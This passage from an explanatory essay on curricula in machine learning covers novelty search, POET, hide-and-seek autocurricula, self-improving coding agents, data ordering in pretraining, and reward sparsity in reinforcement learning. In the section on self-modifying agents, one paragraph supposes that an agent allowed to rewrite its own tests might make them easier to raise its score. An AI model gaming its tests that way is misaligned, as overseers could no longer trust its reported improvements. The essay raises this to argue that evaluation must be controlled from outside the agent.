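ρ(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours),

where the neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there earns almost nothing. The program uses the goal only to check whether a robot has reached it.

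The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal. Some runs gave every robot a random score as a further comparison.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Novelty search also did better at teaching two-legged robots to walk. Its best robots travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance travelled. Selecting for distance can favour a robot that falls a long way forward, but novelty search soon stops favouring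 falls because it has already found the different ways to fall.

Novelty search has no curriculum in the usual sense, because the maze never changes and nobody decides which behaviour should come next. But as the archive of past behaviours fills up, it becomes harder for a behaviour to count as new, much as Avida's parasites made familiar ways of feeding unsafe.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and earn rewards by stopping at one new spot after another on the empty ground outside. Learning to get around walls was no more novel than wandering off at a slightly different angle. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search can depend on limits to what an agent can do. On a long parity task, for example, nothing would guide a search for new sets to the right one early.

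Novelty search can still work when the space of behaviours is large. It solved the enclosed maze about as quickly when the researchers described each robot by 200 points along its path as when they used only its final position. They think this is because the networks began small and grew, so simple behaviours appeared before erratic ones. The missing walls did more harm because they made it easy to find behaviours that were new but useless.

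A person also has to decide what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their distance from the goal alone, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places counted as the same. Comparing final positions works well in a maze because the task is to reach a place, so a designer who chooses this measure supplies knowledge of the task, though not the route.

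### Steps that don't resemble the goal

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument to ambitious goals in general, claiming that the more ambitious the goal, the less its score helps in finding a way to reach it. The computer is a standard example. Nobody could have invented it by rewarding faster and faster abacuses, because it needed electricity and vacuum tubes, which people had developed for other purposes. Microwave ovens similarly came from radar research. Stanley and Lehman add in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that jazz and blues led to rock and roll, though nobody was aiming for it.

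If this is generally true, a planned curriculum for human-level intelligence is likely to contain the wrong lessons, because its designers will choose tasks that look like parts of intelligence. But the evidence is a set of successes picked in hindsight, and many other inventions didn't lead to a major advance. People also reached the Moon by planning, although they already had rockets when they started.

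The examples also don't show that people should work without goals, since the engineers who developed radar wanted to detect aircraft and ships. A better lesson may be that many people should pursue different goals and borrow one another's results. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is simply better than goal-directed search. They suggested using novelty to find a rough solution and a score to refine it.

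A plan may also succeed and still keep the learner from finding a better solution. In the airport example, the child who learns to walk may never discover flying. Rosa and Feyereisl also saw an advantage in this, because a machine that reuses the skills it was taught is less likely to invent a harmful strategy that nobody foresaw.

### Generating the obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that trains agents for many goals at once and tests whether a solution to one helps with another. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. A run begins with a single flat course and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

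1. **Mutation.** When a walker does well enough on its course, the program may copy the course with random changes, such as higher stumps or a wider gap.
2. **Filtering.** The program tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. Once there are 20 active courses, each new one replaces the oldest.
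3. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** The program regularly tests every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

About half of the attempts to find a better walker for a course succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand and jump. Nearly 800 rounds after the move, a copy of the upright walker returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. With further practice it scored 349, while the shuffler scored only 309 after the same amount of training. The shuffler was stuck, like the child who never discovers flying, and a copy of it improved by practicing on a course that looked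 like a harder task rather than a lesson in walking on flat ground.

Nobody chose the order of the courses or a final course for the walkers to reach, so in that sense the curriculum is unplanned. But people designed the filter that keeps the difficulty within a useful range. Nature has no such filter, so a species can face a change far too hard for it.

Wang and colleagues compared POET with two simpler methods. The first was to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best scores from direct training were 18 on a course with wide gaps, 40 on one with rugged ground and 14 on one with high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle.

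The second method was a planned curriculum. It started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small steps towards those of the target course. A walker moved on when it scored 200, the score POET also required before copying a course. The curriculum often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the other two. The hardest courses had stumps at least 1.2 times as high as those in a standard test, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. POET solved none of these when the researchers turned off transfers between courses, so generating a sequence of courses wasn't enough on its own either.

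This is good evidence that raising the difficulty can fail, but weaker evidence against planning in general. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, which favours POET. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a target chosen beforehand, whereas a teacher usually has a particular target in mind. A more skilful teacher might also have designed better lessons than a steady increase in every obstacle.

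The way training was counted also favoured POET. The planned curriculum received as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, which left out POET's training on other branches, some of which turned out to be useless. With 20 active courses, POET's total could have been up to 20 times as large. But a single POET run solved many different courses, so counting all of its training towards one of them would also be unfair.

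In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with landscapes of almost any shape. They selected 15 targets from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. The planned curriculum now began with a flattened version of the target landscape and raised it to full height in steps of 2%. They also tried two training methods. Both could solve targets from the early part of a run, but they did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones. The earlier failure was therefore not limited to one plan or one training method, though the targets were again ones that POET had already solved.

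Gomez and Miikkulainen's plan also raised the difficulty, and it worked, probably because the predator learned skills in slower chases that it needed for faster ones. A walker trained on a flattened landscape may learn little about climbing, and may even pick up habits that get in the way later. How well a planned curriculum works depends on whether the easier task requires the same skills as the harder one, which can be hard to judge by looking at the tasks.

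Generated stages have limits too. The original POET ran out of new kinds of course after about 20,000 rounds because its designers had given it only a few types of obstacle. The enhanced version kept producing solvable new challenges throughout its 60,000 rounds, but Wang and colleagues expected it to run out eventually, because a two-legged walker is physically limited in the ground it can cross.

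### Opponents as a source of challenges

Opponents can supply new challenges even when the surroundings offer none. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders got a reward of 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents could push objects or lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

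Each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve:

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | from early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb into the shelters on ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
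| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride a box only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on it and holding it, which no real person could do. A planned curriculum could hardly have included box riding, since the designers didn't know it was possible.

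People still made many of the choices that the sequence depended on. They put ramps and boxes in the space, wrote the rules, and penalised agents that wandered too far outside the play area. When the starting positions and layouts varied less from game to game, fewer strategies emerged. Baker and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to get beyond the sixth strategy in this environment.

They compared hide-and-seek with a method that, somewhat like novelty search, rewards a lone agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. When the program counted only the locations of the boxes, the agent moved them a lot. When it also counted features such as rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less, because it could find new situations without doing anything interesting. In hide-and-seek, nobody had to specify which features mattered, because competition made some of them matter.

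But the skills transferred poorly to other tasks. On three of five tests in the same simulated world, including one that required placing boxes at marked sites, the trained agents did slightly better than both untrained agents and agents trained to seek rare situations. On a test of building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents, although they had built shelters in millions of games. By GoodAI's standard for gradual learning, that experience should have reduced the work of learning this task.

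The experiment shows that a simple contest can produce a long series of skills. It doesn't show that opponents teach better than a planned course, since Baker and colleagues didn't train any seekers with lessons on ramps and boxes. Arms races are also unreliable. Lehman and Stanley list several ways they fail: both sides may settle at a mediocre level, both may cycle through the same strategies, or one may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing.

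### Should environments be designed at all?

Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that competition at a fixed task has a further limit. However long agents play Go against each other, they will not learn to write poetry or do philosophy. The environment would also have to change, and eventually the rewards would too.

Jeff Clune, who helped lead the work on POET, made this idea part of a broader proposal in *AI-GAs*, short for AI-generating algorithms. These algorithms would start from simple conditions and produce general AI with as little human design as possible. They would have to find good structures for neural networks, improve how the networks learn, and generate suitable environments for them. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest of the three and the least understood.

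One of Clune's arguments comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and other features and let the machine learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole process from data and performed better. He expects the same to happen in other parts of AI research, and he lists curricula and competition between agents among the things a machine could learn to create.

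The history of computer vision supports this only in part. The networks learned their own features, which replaced the ones people had designed, but people still chose the task and labelled the pictures.

Clune also argued that we know this approach is possible because evolution has already worked this way. He acknowledged that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that researchers would need an abstraction of whatever made it succeed that needed less computation. It is also unclear how lucky evolution was. Clune thought his approach was somewhat more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain and wanted researchers to pursue both.

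### Tasks and agents written by language models

POET could vary only the obstacles its designers had made possible. A language model that writes code can describe a much wider range of tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2025), Faldor and colleagues used language models to write the code for new simulated environments and to judge whether each new task was interestingly different from earlier ones. This addresses the problem of the maze with missing walls, because a person would soon lose interest in more empty ground, and the model can imitate that judgement. But the model learned this judgement from human writing, so people still influence which tasks come next, even if nobody chooses each one.

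In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues used one language model to invent programming problems and solve them, and checked the answers by running the code. The model received no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solved, and otherwise received more for harder problems. This works much like POET's filter, and no human teacher supplied a list of problems. The researchers still chose the types of problem, the method of checking and the rule for rewarding difficulty, and the model had already learned from a large amount of human text.

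Other systems keep the tasks fixed and change the agent. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* tests changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with the instructions and tools it uses. The agent modifies its own code, and the system adds working new versions to an archive. Any version in the archive can become the parent of the next, so a mediocre agent can still be a step toward a better one. On a set of real software problems, the share solved rose from 20% to 50%, and the system did worse without the archive.

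This is an incremental path without a curriculum, since the agents always face the same kind of problem. The agents can change their own instructions and tools, but people still determined much of the process. Researchers fixed the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and people also supplied the test problems and the language model.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such work, describes two later variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine bases its choices on clades, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. This is a response to deception, because an agent with a poor score may have excellent descendants, just as a robot far from the goal may be on the right route through a maze. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem instead of waiting for a separate round of evolution.

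In principle, researchers could also let these agents rewrite the rules of the search and the tests used to evaluate them. But an agent might then raise its score by making the tests easier, so someone or something outside the agent would still have to decide what counts as an improvement.

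## Do neural networks need their training material in order?

During pretraining, the language models that write tasks for other agents learn to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. They later learn by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give feedback only at the end of a long solution. Starting with easier material therefore matters much more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

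### From "starting small" to shuffled pictures

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Many of the sentences had relative clauses, so a verb could depend on a noun several words back. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when it began with simple ones. It also succeeded on unsorted sentences if its memory was short at first and then grew. Elman called this the importance of starting small, and suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language.

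In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm the earlier finding that networks need to start small. Their networks learned similar languages from full sentences without difficulty, and often did worse when they started small. When a network fails without stages, the cause may be unsuitable training settings.

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues made "curriculum learning" a standard term in 2009. In one of their experiments, a network classified irregular shapes better if it had first been trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. In another, a language model did somewhat better when its vocabulary grew in steps from 5,000 words to 20,000.

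In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They rated a picture as easy if networks that had not been trained on it usually classified it correctly. They started training on some of the pictures and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, ordering the pictures from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or randomly. After a normal amount of training, none of the three orders did significantly better than ordinary shuffling. Starting with easy pictures helped when the researchers cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, or when some of the labels were wrong.

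They also found that networks trained on shuffled pictures learn them in a fairly consistent order, especially if the networks have similar designs. Showing the easy pictures first hardly changed this order, but showing the hardest first did. An easy-first curriculum may therefore add little because it repeats an order the network would follow anyway.

### How a network finds stages in shuffled text

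Something similar happens with text, because learning frequent, simple patterns reduces the average error most. An untrained network that gives each of 50,000 words the same probability has an error of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per word. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the". If the network learns only this, its error on each "the" falls to 4.3 bits, and its average error over all words falls by about half a bit. Another word might appear once in a million words and always follow the same rare phrase. Learning to predict it perfectly would reduce the average error by about 0.000016 bits, some 30,000 times less.

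Gradient descent reduces the average error, so common patterns dominate the early changes to the network. Once the network has learned them, they contribute little to the remaining error, and rarer patterns have more influence. Some patterns also depend on others. A network can hardly learn that a verb agrees with its subject before it has some way to tell verbs from nouns. As with the staircase functions, the network follows an incremental path without a curriculum, because ordinary sentences contain patterns at many levels of difficulty.

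Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, looked for such stages directly. They trained networks with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 300 billion tokens of text. The passages were either in random order or sorted by the age at which people usually learn their words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of their verbs. In a statistical analysis of the smallest networks, they found the same sequence of phases under every order, though sorting changed how long a network spent in each phase. The analysis allowed for only five phases, so it could have missed finer differences.

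### Sorting text by difficulty

A curriculum ought to help most when there is little training text. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, with a limit of 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 teams, or 42%, tried a curriculum in the first contest, and that most of them got no consistent improvement. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), curricula were again the most common approach the following year.

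*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was the most common approach for the third time in 2025. But the best entries changed what the network had to predict, how it was built or how it trained. Some of these changes also control difficulty. One winner in the 10-million-word category learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program kept choosing to hide words that the model predicted poorly. The previous year's winning design, which the organisers used as a baseline, trained on passages of 128 tokens at first and 512 at the end. The contest results are therefore evidence against sorting a collection from easy to hard, but less clear evidence against adjusting difficulty in other ways.

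People may also misjudge which texts are difficult for a network. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, derived the ratings from a network instead. They first trained it on text in random order, then measured how closely the change each document would make to the network resembled the average change from all the documents. Typical documents score higher on this measure of influence than odd ones. The researchers then trained new networks on the same text sorted by influence. On the 10-million-word BabyLM collection, the best orders raised average accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for one type of network (RoBERTa, with 126 million parameters) and by more than 4 points for another (Llama, with 97 million).

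These large gains are poor evidence for going from easy to hard, because neither ascending nor descending order was consistently better. RoBERTa also gained almost 12 points from a handmade order that began with speech to children and ended with books, so human judgement was not always the problem. RoBERTa had a lot of room to improve, with an accuracy of 46.6% when trained in random order, against Llama's 54.1%. The method also requires a complete training run to work out the order for the next one.

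Order did matter in *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), which used articles in simple and everyday language. Adding the simple articles to the training data brought no overall improvement. Training on them first made the model better at predicting text, while starting with the everyday articles made it worse.

The most favourable results come from Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, mostly with 500 million parameters, and rated text by six measures, including readability, variety of vocabulary and how far a file-compression program could shrink it. With the better combinations of measure and schedule, models reached the same or nearly the same score as models trained on shuffled text in 18–45% fewer steps. The largest savings were for reaching 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score, and the largest saving for matching that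 score fully was about 42%.

The advantage was largest early on and then narrowed. It lasted longer when models read sorted text first and then an equal amount of shuffled text. The best model trained this way scored 3.5% higher than one that read only shuffled text. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also benefited.

Sorting can help simply because it postpones bad text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the text that a model had read before its best score and trained another model on it. This model did better than the ordinary baseline but worse than the one that had read the same text in sorted order, so part of the gain came from the selection of text and part from its order.

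In Elgaar and Amiri's longer runs, sorting the training material by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but sorting it by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14. Small models trained in random order became unstable late in training, and sorting largely prevented this. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its benefit. The differences in stability mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, which suggests that sorting helps mainly when a network is short of capacity. But sorting also changed when the networks were trained on computer code, medical abstracts and web pages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

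Even a saving of 45% makes training only 1.8 times as fast. This supports the weak claim that a curriculum makes learning quicker. In all these comparisons, the shuffled models learned too.

### Saving the best text for last

Developers of language models more often order text by quality. They begin with a large amount of ordinary web text and end with a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, such as textbooks and mathematical proofs. They do this because a network partly forgets what it learned earlier, so later material has more influence on the finished model.

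How much a training example influences a network depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. Developers usually reduce this rate almost to zero towards the end of training, so that random differences between examples have little effect. But if the best text comes last, the network changes least when it trains on that text. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. Instead of reducing the rate, they kept it constant and averaged the last few saved versions of the model, which also smooths out random differences.

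| Order of text | Learning rate | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | reduced almost to zero | 50.56 |
| Worst to best | reduced almost to zero | 50.34 |
| Shuffled | constant, with averaging | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | constant, with averaging | 50.95 |

Sorting the text raised the score by a full point when the learning rate was constant, but it made no difference when the rate was reduced as usual. However, shuffled text does better when the rate falls, so the constant-rate test compares sorted text with a weak baseline. The gain over the best shuffled result in the table was only 0.39 points. It rose to 1.64 when the researchers averaged the last versions of the model and reduced the rate only to about a third of its peak. Zhang and colleagues also used a constant rate for every model, so their shuffled models might have done better with a falling one.

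Other experiments also found that timing matters. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly hurt when it had been falling all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the finished model on every batch of its training text to see which batches it had retained best. High-quality text helped most when the researchers inserted it at the points in training where those batches had appeared. When the learning rate dropped sharply near the end, the best place was just before the drop.

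Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, explain such results with a simplified mathematical model. Leaving out constant factors, the error after training for a time t is

t^(−s) + the sum, over all earlier times τ, of K(t − τ) · σ²(τ) / b(τ).

The first term is what the network still has to learn, and a smaller s means a harder problem. In the sum, σ² is the amount of noise in the text at time τ, and b is the batch size, the number of examples that the program averages before each change to the network. The factor K is smaller for moments further in the past, so early noise does little harm. If the batch size is constant, the cleanest text should therefore come last. But when noise is the main obstacle and the batch size follows the best possible schedule, clean text is equally useful at any point.

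They used the theory to design a training schedule that reduces the batch size when the good text begins and raises it again at the end. For a model with 15 billion parameters, this improved average accuracy by 1.7 points over a standard schedule.

None of this requires simple skills to come before complex ones. In Zhu and colleagues' model, good and bad text teach the same thing, but good text teaches it more clearly. Putting the best text last is a planned order, but it helps because of how networks forget and average out noise, not because it builds skills step by step.

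### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model has to solve a mathematics problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Many developers use group-relative methods, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the best known. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) sets out, the weight of attempt i is

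(rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all attempts succeed.

If the model solves the problem with probability p, a group contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G.

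For p = 0.0001 and G = 16, this is about 0.16%. The model would need an average of about 625 groups, or 10,000 attempts, to produce one group it could learn from.

The model learns fastest when it succeeds about half the time. Let q be the share of successes in a group. The standard deviation is then √(q(1 − q)). Each success has a weight of (1 − q)/σ and each failure a weight of −q/σ. For example, a single success among 16 attempts has a weight of about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures has a weight of about −0.26. In a simple model where one adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds of success, determines how often the learner succeeds, the average push towards success works out to be σ itself. It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and largest when q is one half. Averaging over all the groups of 16 that could occur gives:

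| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures | Average push, compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 53% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 8% |

Some variants of the method don't divide by σ, which favours problems of medium difficulty even more. But the table measures only how quickly a model improves on one problem, so it can't predict whether practising on that problem will help with a harder one.

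### Easier tasks can open up harder ones

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their language model never solved by itself. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was already pretrained and instruction-tuned. It was given a list of connections between points that form a star, and had to find the route from the centre to the tip of a particular branch. In the hard version, the star has ten branches of ten points each.

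Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, and three methods intended for such situations also failed. One encourages a model to make varied attempts so that at least one might succeed. The other two reward individual steps according to how much they raise the chance of a correct ending, but when no continuation ends correctly, all steps look equally bad. The researchers then used stronger models, which could often solve the task, to help evaluate the steps. The learner now received feedback but still didn't solve the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

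Prakash and Buvanesh then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points each. Ordinary reinforcement learning could now solve the hard problems too. A model trained only on the easier problems solved about 65% of the hard ones, and one trained on the mixture solved about 85%.

Other easy problems didn't help. When the easier half had two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which works poorly when there are ten. When it had five branches of two points, the model learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. In both cases it mastered the easy half and made no progress on the hard half. An easier task has to require the same skill as the hard one, as in the experiments with simulated predators and walkers.

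The model trained on easy and hard problems mixed together throughout, but the hard ones had no effect until it had learned enough from the easy ones to solve a hard one occasionally. This setup resembles the Avida environment that rewarded all nine functions from the first generation. The experiment is strong evidence that a learner may need easier tasks but may not need anyone to put them in order. However, it used only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and most runs ended after a day or 1,000 rounds of training.

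### What difficulty schedules add

If easy and hard problems can be mixed at random, a schedule that chooses among them mainly saves computation. Suppose only a tenth of the problems in a collection are currently at a useful difficulty. Choosing at random wastes nine-tenths of the attempts, but the model still learns from the rest, and as it improves, other problems become useful. A perfect schedule would be about ten times as fast. If every problem is far too hard, the model won't learn from them in any order.

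The saving can still decide whether a laboratory can afford the training. DAPO makes a group of attempts at a problem, and if they all fail or all succeed, it discards them and tries another problem. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on Sudoku puzzles presented as pictures, notes that on hard problems this can use up most of the attempts before finding anything useful. AdaC-GRPO therefore tracks the model's recent success rate and chooses a suitable difficulty before making the attempts. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) likewise treats a problem's value as changing with the model's ability, so no order fixed in advance can be right for every model.

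A system can also invent problems that its collection lacks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* describes R-Zero, in which two copies of a language model act as proposer and solver. The proposer gets the most reward for mathematics problems on which about half of the solver's answers match its most common answer. A problem is probably too easy if nearly all of them match, and too hard or badly posed if few do. This reward keeps the difficulty close to the middle of the table above, without a teacher. The proposer also loses reward for near-copies of its other problems.

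R-Zero has no answer key, however. It treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If the solver gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, training will reinforce the mistake. The method depends on the most common answer being right, which is least likely on the hardest problems. Absolute Zero, which generates programming problems, avoids this by running the code to find the answer.

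Giving a model part of the solution is another way to make a hard problem easier. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes all ten about 0.01% of the time (0.4¹⁰), so it almost never receives a reward. If it starts with the first nine steps done, it succeeds 40% of the time. Once it gets the last step right 90% of the time, it can start one step earlier and succeed 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). Once it gets every step right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem without help about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

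This is why gradually hiding a worked solution succeeded on the chain of parity problems when ordinary reinforcement learning did not. It lets the model solve a problem that it would practically never have solved by guessing, so it does more than save computation. But somebody must already have the solution, so hints fully count as guidance. Giving the model easier problems instead requires less guidance, because the person who supplies them doesn't need to know how to solve the hard ones.

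### The order of the training phases

Language models usually go through the same training phases in the same order. They learn to predict text, then to imitate good answers to questions and instructions, and then to solve tasks by reinforcement learning. This is a coarse planned curriculum, even when developers shuffle the material within each phase. Many developers also split the first phase, pretraining, into stages. Luo and colleagues mention OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash as models trained first on mostly web text and then on mostly high-quality text. Elgaar and Amiri note that Olmo 3's training added a stage for long documents.

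Pretraining comes before training with rewards because an untrained network would almost never receive a reward if only correct answers earned one. Choosing at random among 50,000 tokens, it has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer. Pretraining gives the network feedback on its prediction of every token from the beginning, and the pretrained model can then produce correct solutions often enough for rewards to work.

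The instruction phase is easier to leave out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model's success rate on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. Group-relative training works well at that initial success rate. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek trained the related model R1 on a small number of worked examples before reinforcement learning.

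A training phase can also give worse results on its own and still prepare a model better for the next phase. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared learning rate schedules in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models that kept a constant learning rate throughout pretraining did better after the instruction phase than those whose rate was reduced, although reducing the rate is the usual way to get the lowest pretraining error.

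Reinforcement learning can work without pretraining when a task provides its own easy versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go from random play, with no human games to study. It received a reward only at the end of each game, but because it played against itself, its opponent was always about equally strong. It won about as often as it lost, so it had both successes and failures to learn from at every level of skill. A fixed mathematics problem doesn't become easier for a beginner, so someone has to supply easier problems, hints or a pretrained model.

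## Have language models skipped evolution's path or inherited its results?

A pretrained model can start on hard mathematics problems without having had to find food, escape a predator or keep its balance. Our ancestors did these things for hundreds of millions of years before anyone proved a theorem, so language models seem to have skipped most of evolution's path. But they learned from text written by people whose ancestors followed that path, so they may have inherited its results.

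### Mathematics before laundry

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from the timeline of evolution that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once an animal can sense its surroundings and move about in them well enough to stay alive. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and fish and insects took about three billion more years to appear. Apes, humans, farming and writing all arrived in the last small fraction of that history. Brooks wanted researchers to start with simple but complete robots that could cope with the real world, then add abilities in layers.

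He argues that sensing and moving are harder than reasoning, and that reasoning has to be built on them. Evolution's timetable is weak evidence for either claim. Low oxygen may have caused much of the delay, and one ability can precede another without being its foundation. Machines offer a separate way to test both claims.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%.

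Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

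Anthropic found in mid-2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the body. With such a controller, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, though this success may partly reflect the controller's earlier training.

These results support Brooks's claim about difficulty, since loading a dishwasher has proved harder for machines than some research mathematics. But they contradict his claim about order, at least for mathematics, because the models didn't need to master physical tasks first.

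The gap is also closing quickly. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) still described language models as good at advanced mathematics but lacking an understanding of the physical world. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the average success rate of OpenAI's best model on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. One task was to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

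Physical skill even seems to develop from abstract skill in language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 models and found that those better at programming were usually also better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (identical rankings would give 1). This makes sense if a model controls a robot by writing code. Programming would then be an intermediate step towards handling objects, which reverses Brooks's order. However, the newest leading models controlled robots considerably better than their programming scores predicted, and Playground suspects that developers had trained them specifically for robotics.

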